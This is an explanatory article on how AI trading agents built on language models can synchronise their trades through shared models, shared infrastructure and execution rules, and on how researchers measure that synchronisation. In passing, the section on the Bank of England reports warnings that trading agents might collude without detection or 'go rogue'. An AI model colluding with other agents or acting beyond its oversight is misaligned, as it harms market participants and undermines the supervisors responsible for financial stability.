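# Correlated trading by AI agents: how shared models, shared infrastructure and execution rules synchronise trades

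## How an AI trading agent turns information into a trade

An AI trading agent is a computer system that gathers information about financial markets, decides what to buy or sell, and proposes or places trades with some freedom of action. Many recent agents use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text, to read news and company reports and infer what they imply for prices. Banks, asset managers, hedge funds and private investors can each run their own agents. If those agents are similar, use the same data or follow similar rules for placing orders, they may all sell the same share within the same few minutes, even though no firm has told another what it is doing. Synchronisation means that agents' trades are similar in direction, timing or both.

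Automated trading is much older than language models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history of automated trading into three generations by how much of the work the machine does. The first generation of algorithms followed explicit rules, for instance to split a large order into small pieces. Machine-learning models later forecast returns and volatility, but people still decided how to use the forecasts. The newest systems handle most of the process, from reading the news to preparing the order, and a single firm may well run all three kinds at the same time. Research on the newest kind has grown quickly. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies from a search that ran to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, researchers built a system that issues tradable actions and tested it in a backtest (a replay of past prices), a simulation,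 a benchmark or live trading.

### From an earnings report to a sale

Gong divides an agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. The following example traces one piece of news through them. Suppose a fund owns 400,000 shares in a clothing retailer, which trade at £10. One morning the retailer reports a quarterly profit a fifth below analysts' expectations, and the fund's agent picks up the report.

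The data layer collects the report, the live share price, news stories and the fund's records of its holdings. A price feed may update thousands of times a second, while company accounts come once a quarter, so the layer has to timestamp everything on a common clock and record each item's source. A mistake at this stage can make every later step wrong. If the agent pairs the new report with a price from a minute before its release, it will infer that the market has not yet reacted, when the shares may already have dropped to £9.

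In the reasoning layer, the agent works out what the news means, usually with more than one model. A language model reads the report and finds, say, that sales fell in every region. A retrieval system fetches earlier reports for comparison, a statistical model forecasts how far the shares may move, and an optimisation program uses the forecast to choose a better mix of holdings. The agent may also keep a memory of earlier decisions and their results. Gong places memory inside this layer, while Xia and colleagues treat it as a separate component alongside perception, reasoning and execution.

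The strategy layer turns the analysis into a proposal to sell 200,000 shares now. Gong calls this kind of proposal a "decision object" because it contains more than a forecast. It can include a confidence score, a risk estimate, an assessment of how easily the market could absorb the sale, and a written explanation. It also has to satisfy practical constraints such as the fund's mandate, trading costs and regulation.

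Execution with control is the layer that turns the proposal into orders, subject to the firm's rules. Order-management software prepares the orders and sends them to the exchange through a direct or brokered connection. The controls include approval steps, position limits, audit logs and an emergency stop. In the example, the portfolio manager thinks the proposal is too drastic and approves half. An execution algorithm then sells 100,000 shares in small lots over the afternoon.

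So the agent recommended selling 200,000 shares at once, and the fund in fact sold 100,000 over several hours. The first is the recommendation and the second is the realised trade. Gong writes the link between them as

$$q_{i,t} = \Lambda_i(D_{i,t}; A_i, S_i)$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is the recommendation of agent $i$ at time $t$, $q_{i,t}$ is the realised trade, and $\Lambda_i$ stands for all the approvals, limits and checks in between. $A_i$ is the agent's freedom to act without a person's consent, and $S_i$ is how well people can watch and control it. As Gong points out, two agents with near-identical recommendations can differ sharply in how fast, and on what scale, those recommendations reach the market. Anyone who compares only what agents recommend will therefore misjudge how alike their trades are. The research literature is also thinner on this last layer than its volume suggests: of the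 80 tested systems that Xia and colleagues examined, only 47 came with explicit transaction costs.

### How trades move prices

Only realised trades affect the price, and they do so through order flow, which is buying minus selling over a period. Every share sold is also a share bought, so each trade is counted as a purchase or a sale according to who started it. If a fund insists on selling now, the trade counts as selling, and the trader who was waiting to buy does not cancel it out. Gong's version adds up the realised trades of all participants, weighted by trading capacity, so a large fund counts for more than a small one.

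Price impact is the price change that order flow causes. Suppose that, after the bad report, buyers are bidding for 30,000 of the retailer's shares at £9.00, another 30,000 at £8.98 and 40,000 at £8.95. A fund that sells 100,000 shares in one go uses up all three bids. It receives about £8.97 a share on average, and the next seller has to look for buyers below £8.95. If the fund sells slowly, new buyers have time to arrive and the price may fall less. The price also falls because other traders see heavy selling, suspect that the seller knows something, and lower their own bids.

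Suppose ten funds act on the same earnings report. If five want to sell 100,000 shares each and five want to buy as many, their orders largely cancel and the price hardly moves. If all ten sell in the same minute, they offer a million shares when there are bids for only 100,000, and the price drops. Each fund's decision may be sensible on its own, and no single fund's order is large enough to cause the drop. The lower price then enters the data layer of every agent that follows the share, including those that ignored the report, and some of them may sell in turn. Gong's account is dynamic because trades change the state of the market, which becomes the input to the next round of decisions.

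### Gong's model of a market with many agents

Gong proposes the Agentic Financial Market Model to extend the analysis from one agent to a whole market. The model describes each agent with five variables, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Variable | What it measures | In the retailer example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy depth ($A$) | How far the agent can act without human approval | Whether the agent can sell before the portfolio manager sees the proposal |
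| Model heterogeneity ($H$) | Diversity of models, prompts, data and objectives across agents | Whether the ten funds' agents read the report in different ways |
| Execution coupling ($C$) | How far agents respond to the same triggers on the same timescale | Whether all ten sell within a minute of the release |
| Infrastructure concentration ($V$) | Dependence on the same cloud, model, data or software providers | Whether one company's model reads the report for all ten |
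| Supervisory observability ($S$) | How well the firm or a regulator can reconstruct and interrupt decisions | Whether anyone can find out afterwards why the agents sold |

The claim that bears most directly on synchronisation concerns three of the five. Gong takes the average correlation between the realised trades of every pair of agents, calls it $\rho_t$, and writes

$$\rho_t = \psi(\bar{C}_t,\ 1 - \bar{H}_t,\ \bar{V}_t)$$

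where the bars stand for averages across the market. Synchronisation should rise with execution coupling and with infrastructure concentration, and fall as models become more diverse. The reasoning behind each part is simple enough. Agents that respond to the same trigger at the same speed will tend to trade together. Agents that interpret a signal differently will not all take the same side. And if many firms depend on one provider, a fault at that provider can hit all of them at the same moment, even when the firms look quite separate from outside.

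Gong presents the model as a conceptual framework, "not a calibrated simulation model". The function $\psi$ gives the direction of the effect but not its form, so readers can't use it to calculate whether doubling the number of model providers would cut synchronisation by half or by one per cent. Gong hypothesises that institutions with common providers behave more similarly, but leaves this for others to test. The paper's only empirical work is an exploratory event study, which compares share prices around particular announcements to examine how investors revalued different companies after public disclosures of what AI agents can do. It concerns investors' expectations and uses no records of agents' trades.

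The model also gives each agent its own value of $H$, but heterogeneity is a property of a population, so it is unclear what a single agent's value measures. Some of the variables overlap too. Ten funds that switch to the same language model become less diverse and more dependent on one provider at once, so a researcher who then saw their trades converge could not tell from that alone which change was responsible. Autonomy and supervision help determine each realised trade in the first formula but are missing from the second, although approvals and limits can clearly alter how similar trades are. The framework is still useful because it distinguishes causes that people often conflate, and its predictions are specific enough to test.

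### Why agreement can be useful

Synchronised trading can be useful. If the retailer's prospects really have worsened and its shares are now worth £9, a hundred agents selling at £10 bring the price down to £9 sooner, so fewer people overpay. Gong acknowledges that strong coupling may speed up price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what is known, though it can also amplify volatility.

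Agreement among agents becomes dangerous when they agree on something false. Suppose the retailer's profit fell only because of a one-off charge for closing old shops, and each agent has a one in ten chance of missing the footnote that explains it. If a hundred agents make mistakes independently, about ten will sell by mistake, and the other ninety will have good reason to buy if the price drops too far. If all hundred share the same model and prompt, so that they make their mistakes together, there is a nine in ten chance that none of them errs and a one in ten chance that they all do. Average accuracy is the same in both markets, but only in the second can a misread footnote cause a crash. This example illustrates Gong's first proposition, that more diverse agents are more likely to improve prices and less likely to reinforce a common story.

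Agents can also do damage when they are right. A million shares for sale in one minute may push the price to £8 when the news justified a fall only to £9, because there were not enough buyers. Gong's second proposition is that stronger coupling makes herding, sudden withdrawals by buyers and sellers, and larger price swings more likely, even when each agent's own decisions have improved. A high correlation between agents' trades is therefore not evidence of harm by itself, because harm also depends on whether the shared view was accurate and how much selling the market could absorb.

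### How far firms use such agents in late 2026

Agents are common in finance by now, but few of them decide trades on their own. Detailed figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the breakdown. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds.)

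Trading is among the areas where firms are most cautious about using AI. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported from the same survey that the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution remained limited. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's account of a Financial Times report. The same account lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself. The survey responses were self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire. The survey also counts firms rather than trades, so one very large fund with an autonomous agent could affect prices more than fifty small firms without one.

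Over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's digest of a global survey, though these figures cover every kind of financial work. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the investment manager Acadian, discusses AI-driven execution that runs alongside human oversight. Cryptocurrency trading may develop differently. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges, and in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who heads the analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, though his forecast may be optimistic because he works in that business.

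### The Bank of England's warnings and the traders' doubts

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which deals with risks to the financial system as a whole. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, he asked whether firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. He focused on "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* summarised the danger as agents that might collude without detection or make volatility worse. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, but he named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity,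 meaning the presence of traders willing to buy when others want to sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She said that agents could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers. She raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, and described experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

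St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, found that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships are valuable. Both reasons have some merit, but neither always applies. Relationships matter a great deal where dealers negotiate prices with clients, as with many corporate bonds, but very little on an electronic stock exchange. The risk of rogue agents will deter a firm only until its competitors seem to be profiting from their own agents.

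Much of this is compatible with what the officials said. Breeden and Hall described what could happen once agents trade widely, and the traders were guessing when that will be. The survey results support the traders' view on timing, at least for the next year, and the Financial Policy Committee itself judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, as Business Quarter reported. But autonomy is only one of Gong's five variables, and trades can synchronise without it. Four in five of the surveyed firms already have agents that advise people. If those people mostly accept the advice, and it comes from similar models, their firms can end up selling the same shares on the same afternoon even if a human approves every order.

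## Measuring how alike agents' trades are

The mean pairwise correlation, $\rho_t$ in Gong's model, sums up the similarity of a whole population's trades in one number. Two agents have a correlation of 1 if their trades rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if one agent's trades are no guide to the other's, and −1 if one always does the opposite of the other. The formula averages this figure over every pair:

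$$\rho_t = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{corr}(q_{i,t},\ q_{j,t})$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and the realised trade $q_{i,t}$ is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. Three funds whose pairs correlate at 0.8, 0.1 and 0 have a mean of 0.3. The definition is simple, but a researcher who applies it to real trades has to settle several matters that it leaves open, and the answer can depend heavily on them.

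### What the formula leaves open

The subscript $t$ implies a correlation at a single moment, which nobody can calculate because one pair of trades can't show whether two funds tend to trade alike. Researchers usually use a time window instead. For example, they divide a month into minutes, add up each fund's net purchases in every minute, and correlate the two series. The result describes the whole month, so it can miss a short episode. A month on the London Stock Exchange has over 10,000 trading minutes, and ten minutes in which everybody sells will barely change the correlation unless the trades in them are unusually large.

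In a laboratory, researchers can isolate how models respond to identical information, which is rarely possible with records of a real market. For *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and compared each pair of models across them. The scenarios differed in how far the price was from the share's true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers from each model in each scenario. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and in *The Price of Thought* (2026), repeated runs of one model on the same data never selected exactly the same shares. Averaging removes some of this randomness, so it will usually produce a higher correlation than there would be between two real agents that each run once.

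The measured correlation also depends on the length of the interval. Suppose two agents sell the same share ten times a day on the same signals, but one is always five seconds slower. In one-second intervals they never trade together, and their correlation is about zero. In one-minute intervals, eleven in twelve of their sales fall in the same minute, and the correlation is about 0.9. Short intervals therefore make agents look independent when they differ only in speed. Long intervals do not separate agents that reacted to the same news from agents that reacted to each other's effect on the price. In *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) had only quarterly holdings for American pension funds, so they could not tell whether fund managers had moved a price or followed it. It is safer to calculate the correlation at several interval lengths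 and see where it rises.

Gong's average also counts every pair of agents equally, while Gong's order flow weights each agent by its trading capacity. In a market of 100 funds, for example, two might each account for 40% of trading capacity and always trade together, while the other 98 trade independently. Only one of the 4,950 pairs is correlated, so the mean correlation is 0.0002. Weighting each pair by the product of the two funds' shares of capacity raises the mean to 0.47. The unweighted mean is suitable for studying how typical agents behave, and the weighted one for studying pressure on prices.

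Many published figures measure something other than trades. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as quantitative researchers, nine models' rankings of shares had a mean correlation of 0.47. But the lists of each model's 75 top-ranked shares had a mean overlap between models of only 6.1% (shares on both lists divided by shares on either), or about nine shares in common. So models can broadly agree about which shares are attractive and still choose different ones, because the choice depends only on the top of the ranking. Even these lists are a step before realised trades. An overlap is also hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. Two random lists of 75 would share about 11 companies if drawn from 500, and about two if drawn from 3,000.

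### Whose trades to compare

Because every purchase is also someone's sale, Lakonishok and colleagues concluded that there can be no herding in the market as a whole, only within groups of investors. A little algebra shows what happens to the correlation. Suppose $N$ participants' trades all have the same variance $s^2$, and write $r$ for their mean pairwise correlation over the chosen window. The variance of their total is

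$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big) = N s^2 + N(N-1)\, r s^2$$

where $Ns^2$ comes from each agent's own variability and the rest from the links between agents. Across the whole market purchases and sales cancel, so the total is always zero and so is its variance. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

which is −0.11 for ten participants and −0.001 for a thousand. The figure is the same on a calm morning and in a panic, so it is useless as a measure of synchronisation. Order flow escapes the cancellation only because it counts the side that started each trade, which is itself a way of selecting a subgroup.

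A researcher therefore has to pick a group, such as all funds that use AI agents or all agents built on one model, and the choice affects the result. Lakonishok and colleagues described a case in which "growth" managers, who buy fast-growing companies, all buy a share from "value" managers, who look for cheap ones. Each group would be herding, but a sample that combined them would show no herding. They argued that this herding would be harmless, since the two groups would offset each other's effect on the price. That argument is reasonable for quarterly data but less convincing for agents that trade within seconds, because the price can fall a long way before the other group arrives to buy.

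### Why a small correlation matters in a large group

Dividing the total by $N$ gives the agents' average trading, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar q) = \frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{N} + r s^2$$

The term $(1-r)s^2/N$ shrinks towards zero as more agents join, because one agent's purchases offset another's sales. The term $rs^2$, which Ross and colleagues call a floor, does not contain $N$, so it stays the same however many agents there are.

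Agents' combined trades can vary widely even when the agents often disagree. If two agents each buy or sell 10,000 shares with equal probability, a correlation of 0.3 between their trades means that they take the same side only 65% of the time. If 1,000 such agents traded independently, their combined net purchases would have a standard deviation of about 316,000 shares. With a mean correlation of 0.3, it would be about 5.5 million shares, or 17 times as much.

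The effective number of independent agents expresses the same fact in a more intuitive form. It is the number of unrelated agents whose average trading would vary just as much. The average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ unrelated agents has a variance of $s^2/N_{\text{eff}}$, and setting this equal to the variance above gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.3$, the denominator is 300.7 and the effective number is about 3.3. Relative to its size, the combined order flow of the thousand agents varies about as much as that of three or four unrelated agents. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) traces the measure partly to survey statistics, where it is well known that a thousand interviews in three villages contain less information than a thousand interviews across a country.

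| Mean correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit as agents increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$. A correlation of 0.01, which many researchers would dismiss as noise, reduces 1,000 agents to an effective 91. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, saw this plateau in a simulated betting market, although they measured the agents' errors rather than their trades. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as they went from 5 agents to 40. They also note that the formula works only if $r$ is at least $-1/(N-1)$. At that value the denominator is zero and the effective number is infinite,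 as it should be for the whole market, whose average trading never varies.

Different patterns of correlation can give the same effective number, so a value of 3.3 does not mean that the agents form three groups. Among 1,000 agents, it corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.3, which can arise because every pair correlates at 0.3 or because 548 agents trade identically and the rest trade independently. The variance is the same in both cases, but in the second a regulator could focus on the 548 agents. Reporting correlations within and between groups helps to distinguish such cases. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) does this for eleven agents playing a game in which the side with fewer players wins. Agents built on frontier models (the most capable ones) correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.25. The other agents were almost uncorrelated with one another, and pairs with one agent from each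 group had slightly negative correlations. With six frontier agents in the game, the average over all pairs would have been only about 0.05.

The effective number also describes typical variability rather than rare extremes. In Kohli's simulated markets, the mean correlation of trades was almost useless for forecasting market-wide selling.

### Separating common news from other common causes

When a retailer reports a bad quarter and a thousand agents sell, their trades correlate strongly even if the agents have nothing in common except the report. Ross and colleagues remove this effect by splitting each trade into two parts:

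$$a_i = \lambda_i G + e_i$$

where $a_i$ is the trade of agent $i$, $G$ is the gap between the share's true value and its price, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that agent usually responds to the gap, and $e_i$ is the residual, meaning whatever the gap does not explain. They estimate $\lambda_i$ for each agent by regression, which fits the straight line that best relates its trades to the gap. Then they subtract the line's prediction from each actual trade and correlate the residuals.

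Suppose agent A usually sells 1,000 shares for every 10p by which the price exceeds the true value, and agent B sells 500. The retailer's shares trade at £10 and are worth £9, so the lines predict sales of 10,000 and 5,000. In fact A sells 14,000 and B sells 7,000, leaving residuals of 4,000 and 2,000. One such coincidence means little, but if A and B oversell after the same announcements many times, their residuals correlate, and something other than the value of the shares must be linking them. Subtracting the predicted trades can lower the correlation substantially. If news accounts for half the variance of each agent's trades and the other half is independent, the trades correlate at 0.5 and the residuals at 0. For the seven language models, however, much of the correlation remained after the subtraction.

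Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a residual is not necessarily an error. In the experiment with 64 scenarios, they removed only the effect of the gap, though they also varied trends, volatility and analysts' views. If all seven models sensibly traded less when volatility was high, that shared response would count as residual correlation. The method can also remove too much. If every agent sells twice as many shares as bad news warrants, a steeper line fits each agent's trades perfectly and the residuals are zero, so the method removes the shared overreaction along with the effect of the news.

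Outside a laboratory, nobody knows a share's true value, so researchers have to use substitutes such as the difference between reported profit and analysts' forecasts. Any news the substitutes miss ends up in the residuals and makes the agents look more alike than they are.

Even a clean residual correlation does not identify its cause. Ross and colleagues divide the residual further into a component common to agents of one model family, a component common to all agents in the market, and noise specific to each agent. If these account for 20%, 30% and 50% of the residual variance, two agents from the same family correlate at 0.5 and two from different families at 0.3. The difference of 0.2 is the family component's contribution. In their simulated market, the component common to all agents came mainly from the experimental setup. All agents started with identical portfolios, so they ran out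 of cash or shares at about the same time. A researcher who saw only the correlated residuals might have attributed the correlation to the models' reasoning.

### Counting buyers and sellers

Economists were measuring herding among fund managers decades before language models could trade. The measure that Lakonishok and colleagues introduced is still in use, for instance in *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026). It needs only the number of managers who bought a share in a given period, $B$, and the number who sold it, $S$:

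$$H = \left|\frac{B}{B+S} - p\right| - AF$$

Here $p$ is the expected proportion of buyers, which Lakonishok and colleagues calculate from all the shares traded in that period. $AF$ adjusts for chance. It equals the average size the first term would have if every manager decided independently, with probability $p$ of buying.

Suppose ten agents trade a share and eight of them buy, when half are expected to. The first term is $|0.8 - 0.5| = 0.30$. Even if the agents acted independently, the proportion buying would differ from one half by about 0.12 on average. Subtracting this leaves a herding measure $H$ of about 0.18. A six-to-four split gives $0.10 - 0.12 = -0.02$, because it is slightly more even than the average split among independent agents. A single share is weak evidence of herding, since ten independent agents split at least as unevenly as eight to two about one time in nine. Researchers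 therefore average $H$ over thousands of shares and periods. For the 341 pension fund managers whom Lakonishok and colleagues studied, the average was 0.027, which they interpreted as 52.7% of managers on one side of a typical share and 47.3% on the other.

Frey, Herbst and Walter (2014), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding*, showed that this interpretation understates herding, because the adjustment takes away too much when managers really do herd. Suppose each of ten agents has an 80% chance of taking the group's side, a true tilt of 0.30. The measure then averages about 0.18. With 100 agents and the same tilt it averages about 0.26. So measured herding can increase simply because more agents are trading, and anyone who tracks AI agents while their number grows could easily mistake growth for convergence. Frey and colleagues propose a version based on squared deviations, with $n = B + S$:

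$$H_2 = \frac{(B - pn)^2 - n\,p(1-p)}{n(n-1)}$$

They average this over shares and periods, then take the square root. The result approaches the true tilt as the number of observations grows. In their data on German mutual funds from 1998 to 2004, the result was on average 2.8 times the older measure. They still recommend the older measure for testing whether there is any herding.

The squared version can also be converted into a correlation, which connects the two traditions of measurement. When $p$ is one half, $H_2$ is the average covariance between pairs of buying decisions, and dividing it by their variance, 0.25, gives the mean correlation. A tilt of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. A tilt of 0.05, where agents divide 55 to 45, corresponds to 0.01, which is enough to reduce 1,000 agents to the equivalent of 91 independent ones. Herding that looks negligible in a count of buyers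 and sellers can therefore dominate the order flow of a large population.

The measure counts traders rather than shares, so an agent that buys 100 shares counts as much as one that buys a million. Lakonishok and colleagues defended this as the right way to measure herding, but they used money amounts when they studied the effect on prices. The study of Chinese shares counts buy and sell trades instead of managers. Doing this for AI agents would be risky because execution algorithms cut large orders into small pieces. One fund that buys in 100 lots would look like 100 buyers in agreement, with a herding measure of 0.46.

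A more serious weakness is that $p$ is estimated from the same period as the trades being measured. If nine agents in ten sell every share on the same day, $p$ falls to 0.1, each share has exactly the expected proportion of buyers, and the measure comes out below zero. The Bank of England worries most about this kind of event. Lakonishok and colleagues say that they cannot detect herding across the whole stock market. Using a long-run average for $p$ would reveal such a day, but it would also count an ordinary inflow of new savings as herding.

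Price data can partly solve this problem. The study of Chinese shares also measures how far individual shares' returns are from the market's return each day. If this dispersion grows less than proportionally when the market moves sharply, shares are moving more uniformly than usual, which is consistent with correlated trading. The test requires no trading records and covers the whole market, but it cannot show who was trading, and news that affects all companies alike could produce the same pattern.

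Correlations measure departures from each agent's average, so they miss a lean that never changes. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls on 24 American-listed shares from three language models. When all three made a call on the same share in a calm market, 97% of the results were unanimous Buys. This figure excludes every case in which at least one model issued a Hold. Because calls that hardly ever vary have no useful correlation, Zhang instead correlated whether the calls turned out to be right and obtained 0.96. But models that always issue Buys will be right and wrong together, whatever else they have in common. The 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the models share a lean, but poor evidence that they respond alike to events.

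### Agents that fall silent together

The correlation between agents' trades depends on whether they trade at the same time as well as whether they trade in the same direction. Suppose agents always agree on direction, with buying and selling equally likely, but each trades in only one minute out of ten. If they choose their minutes independently, their trades have a correlation of 0.1. If a common trigger makes them all trade in the same minutes, the correlation is 1. What Gong calls execution coupling can therefore raise the correlation tenfold without any change in the models.

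Measures based on the direction of trades can miss agents stopping together. Suppose 100 agents buy and sell independently of one another but rely on the same data feed. When the feed fails, they all stop. Nobody is buying or selling, so there is no common direction, and the correlation of their trades is zero with or without the outages. The herding measure has no buyers or sellers to count, so it skips the period. But if a researcher records only whether each agent traded, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the agents' activity can correlate perfectly. Gong argues that an outage at a common provider makes firms' realised actions more similar. That is true in the ordinary sense, but Gong's formula uses signed trades and would not detect the similarity in this example.

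Agents that stop trading at the same time can do as much harm as agents that sell at the same time. If buyers are bidding for 100,000 shares in the retailer and most of those bids come from agents that stop together, an ordinary sale by one pension fund may push the price down sharply. Researchers should therefore report the correlation of direction and the correlation of activity separately. For agents that make money by posting bids and offers, the data have to include the bids as well as the trades, because an agent can withdraw its bids without trading.

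### Measuring synchronisation without pooling client records

Kohli notes that large-scale data on the combined trading of AI agents do not yet exist. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model trading agents, lists as an open question how a supervisor can examine many agents at once. One obstacle is that the records belong to separate firms, which cannot simply hand over their clients' trades. Kohli proves that they don't need to, because the effective number depends only on a total.

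Each platform first divides every client's net trade by that client's usual trade size, so that all the standardised trades $z_i$ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then adds them up, and the platforms combine their sums into a market-wide total $S_t$ for the day. By the same algebra as before, the average of the squared total is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_t^2] = N + N(N-1)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N^2}{\mathbb{E}[S_t^2]}$$

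If 1,000 clients trade independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the square of their net total averages 1,000. If the mean correlation between clients is 0.3, it averages 300,700, and dividing the square of the number of clients, 1,000,000, by that gives 3.3 again. This calculation uses only the net total and the number of clients, so it doesn't require comparing clients with each other.

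To protect clients further, the platforms combine their sums through secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the total but not the contributions. They also cap each standardised trade and add random noise to the total, so that nobody can work out from the published figures whether a particular client took part. The supervisor subtracts the noise's known variance from the average squared total before calculating the effective number. The noise adds little error because the squared total grows roughly with $N^2$ when trades are correlated, while the noise needed to hide one client does not grow with $N$. Under the strictest privacy setting that Kohli simulated, the median error in the private estimate was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with ten million.

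Protecting privacy limits this measurement less than the time needed to collect enough data. Kohli's formula for the error implies that 750 daily totals, about three years of trading, are enough to estimate the effective number to within roughly 5%. With one month of data, the typical error is about 31%, even without any noise. A supervisor could use daily totals to follow slow changes in how alike agents' trades are, but not to detect herding that began the same day.

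The method also assumes that standardised trades average zero. If 1,000 independent clients each bought more than they sold by a tenth of their usual trade size, the formula would give 91 effective agents. Regular pension contributions could produce this pattern, so the supervisor would need to subtract the long-run average of the total first. Standardising gives a small saver the same weight as a billionaire, and the cap on each trade trims the largest sales, which may matter most in a crash. Kohli tested the method on simulated clients that follow fixed rules, and assumes that the platforms carry out the procedure correctly.

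A total of this kind does not show whether trades are alike because agents share a model or because they react to the same news. But the algebra works for any quantity that platforms can standardise and add up. Each platform could remove the effect of public news from its clients' trades and submit the residuals, which a supervisor could use to estimate the correlation that remains. Or it could submit a count of how many clients traded, which the supervisor could use to estimate how strongly clients tend to refrain from trading at the same time.

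## Why different language models reach similar trades

Competing developers may train their language models on much of the same text and tune them towards the same kinds of answer. If so, their models can misvalue a share in the same way, and two funds with no software, data feed or adviser in common can end up selling it at the same time. A fund that switches to a rival developer's model therefore does not necessarily get an independent assessment.

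### Shared text, shared objectives and shared tuning

Either of two stages of training could make rival language models similar. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The developer then tunes it, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Companies pretrain their models on large parts of the public internet, so rival models learn from many of the same company reports, investment guides and forum arguments. If those texts usually treat a profit warning as a reason to sell, every model picks up the association. Similar objectives could strengthen the effect, because there are fewer ways to predict text well than badly, so models may converge as they improve. Ross and colleagues connect this idea to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that models' internal representations of the world become more alike as the models improve,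 though they note that recent research has challenged it. Tuning may also push different companies' models towards similar answers if the people who rate those answers like the same qualities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, adds that the models share a basic architecture, the transformer. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Spiro tried to separate these causes.

The evidence for the influence of training text is mostly indirect. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models, much like people, extrapolate recent trends too far in their forecasts, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The models may have absorbed this habit from human writing, but a system trained to continue sequences might extrapolate trends whatever investors had written. A clean test would compare the trades of models that differ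 only in their training text, but training them would be very expensive at the scale of commercial models.

Preference tuning is the only explanation supported by a controlled experiment. Begin and colleagues compared models immediately before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question to train a model to make the preferred answer more likely. Copies of each model answered 50 questions, and the researchers correlated the copies' errors. DPO raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In a model with 70 billion, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, so ten copies became equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters instead of 1.9.

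This is good evidence about copies of one model but much weaker evidence about rival models. DPO could raise the correlation between copies just by making each copy's answers less random. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, raised the correlation between copies of one small model from 0.54 (at a temperature of 1.0) to 0.85 (at 0.3). If two companies tuned their models towards opposite answers, each company's copies would agree more with each other while the two models agreed less. Testing whether tuning makes rival models more alike would require correlating them with each other before and after tuning, but Begin and colleagues compared different companies' models only after tuning. Those models' errors correlated at 0.40, against 0.68 for repeated runs of the same model. The questions were also about popular misconceptions, which may lead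 all models to the same wrong answer.

### Errors that different models have in common

Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error on each question was the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). The three models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models function as "a single oracle with noise".

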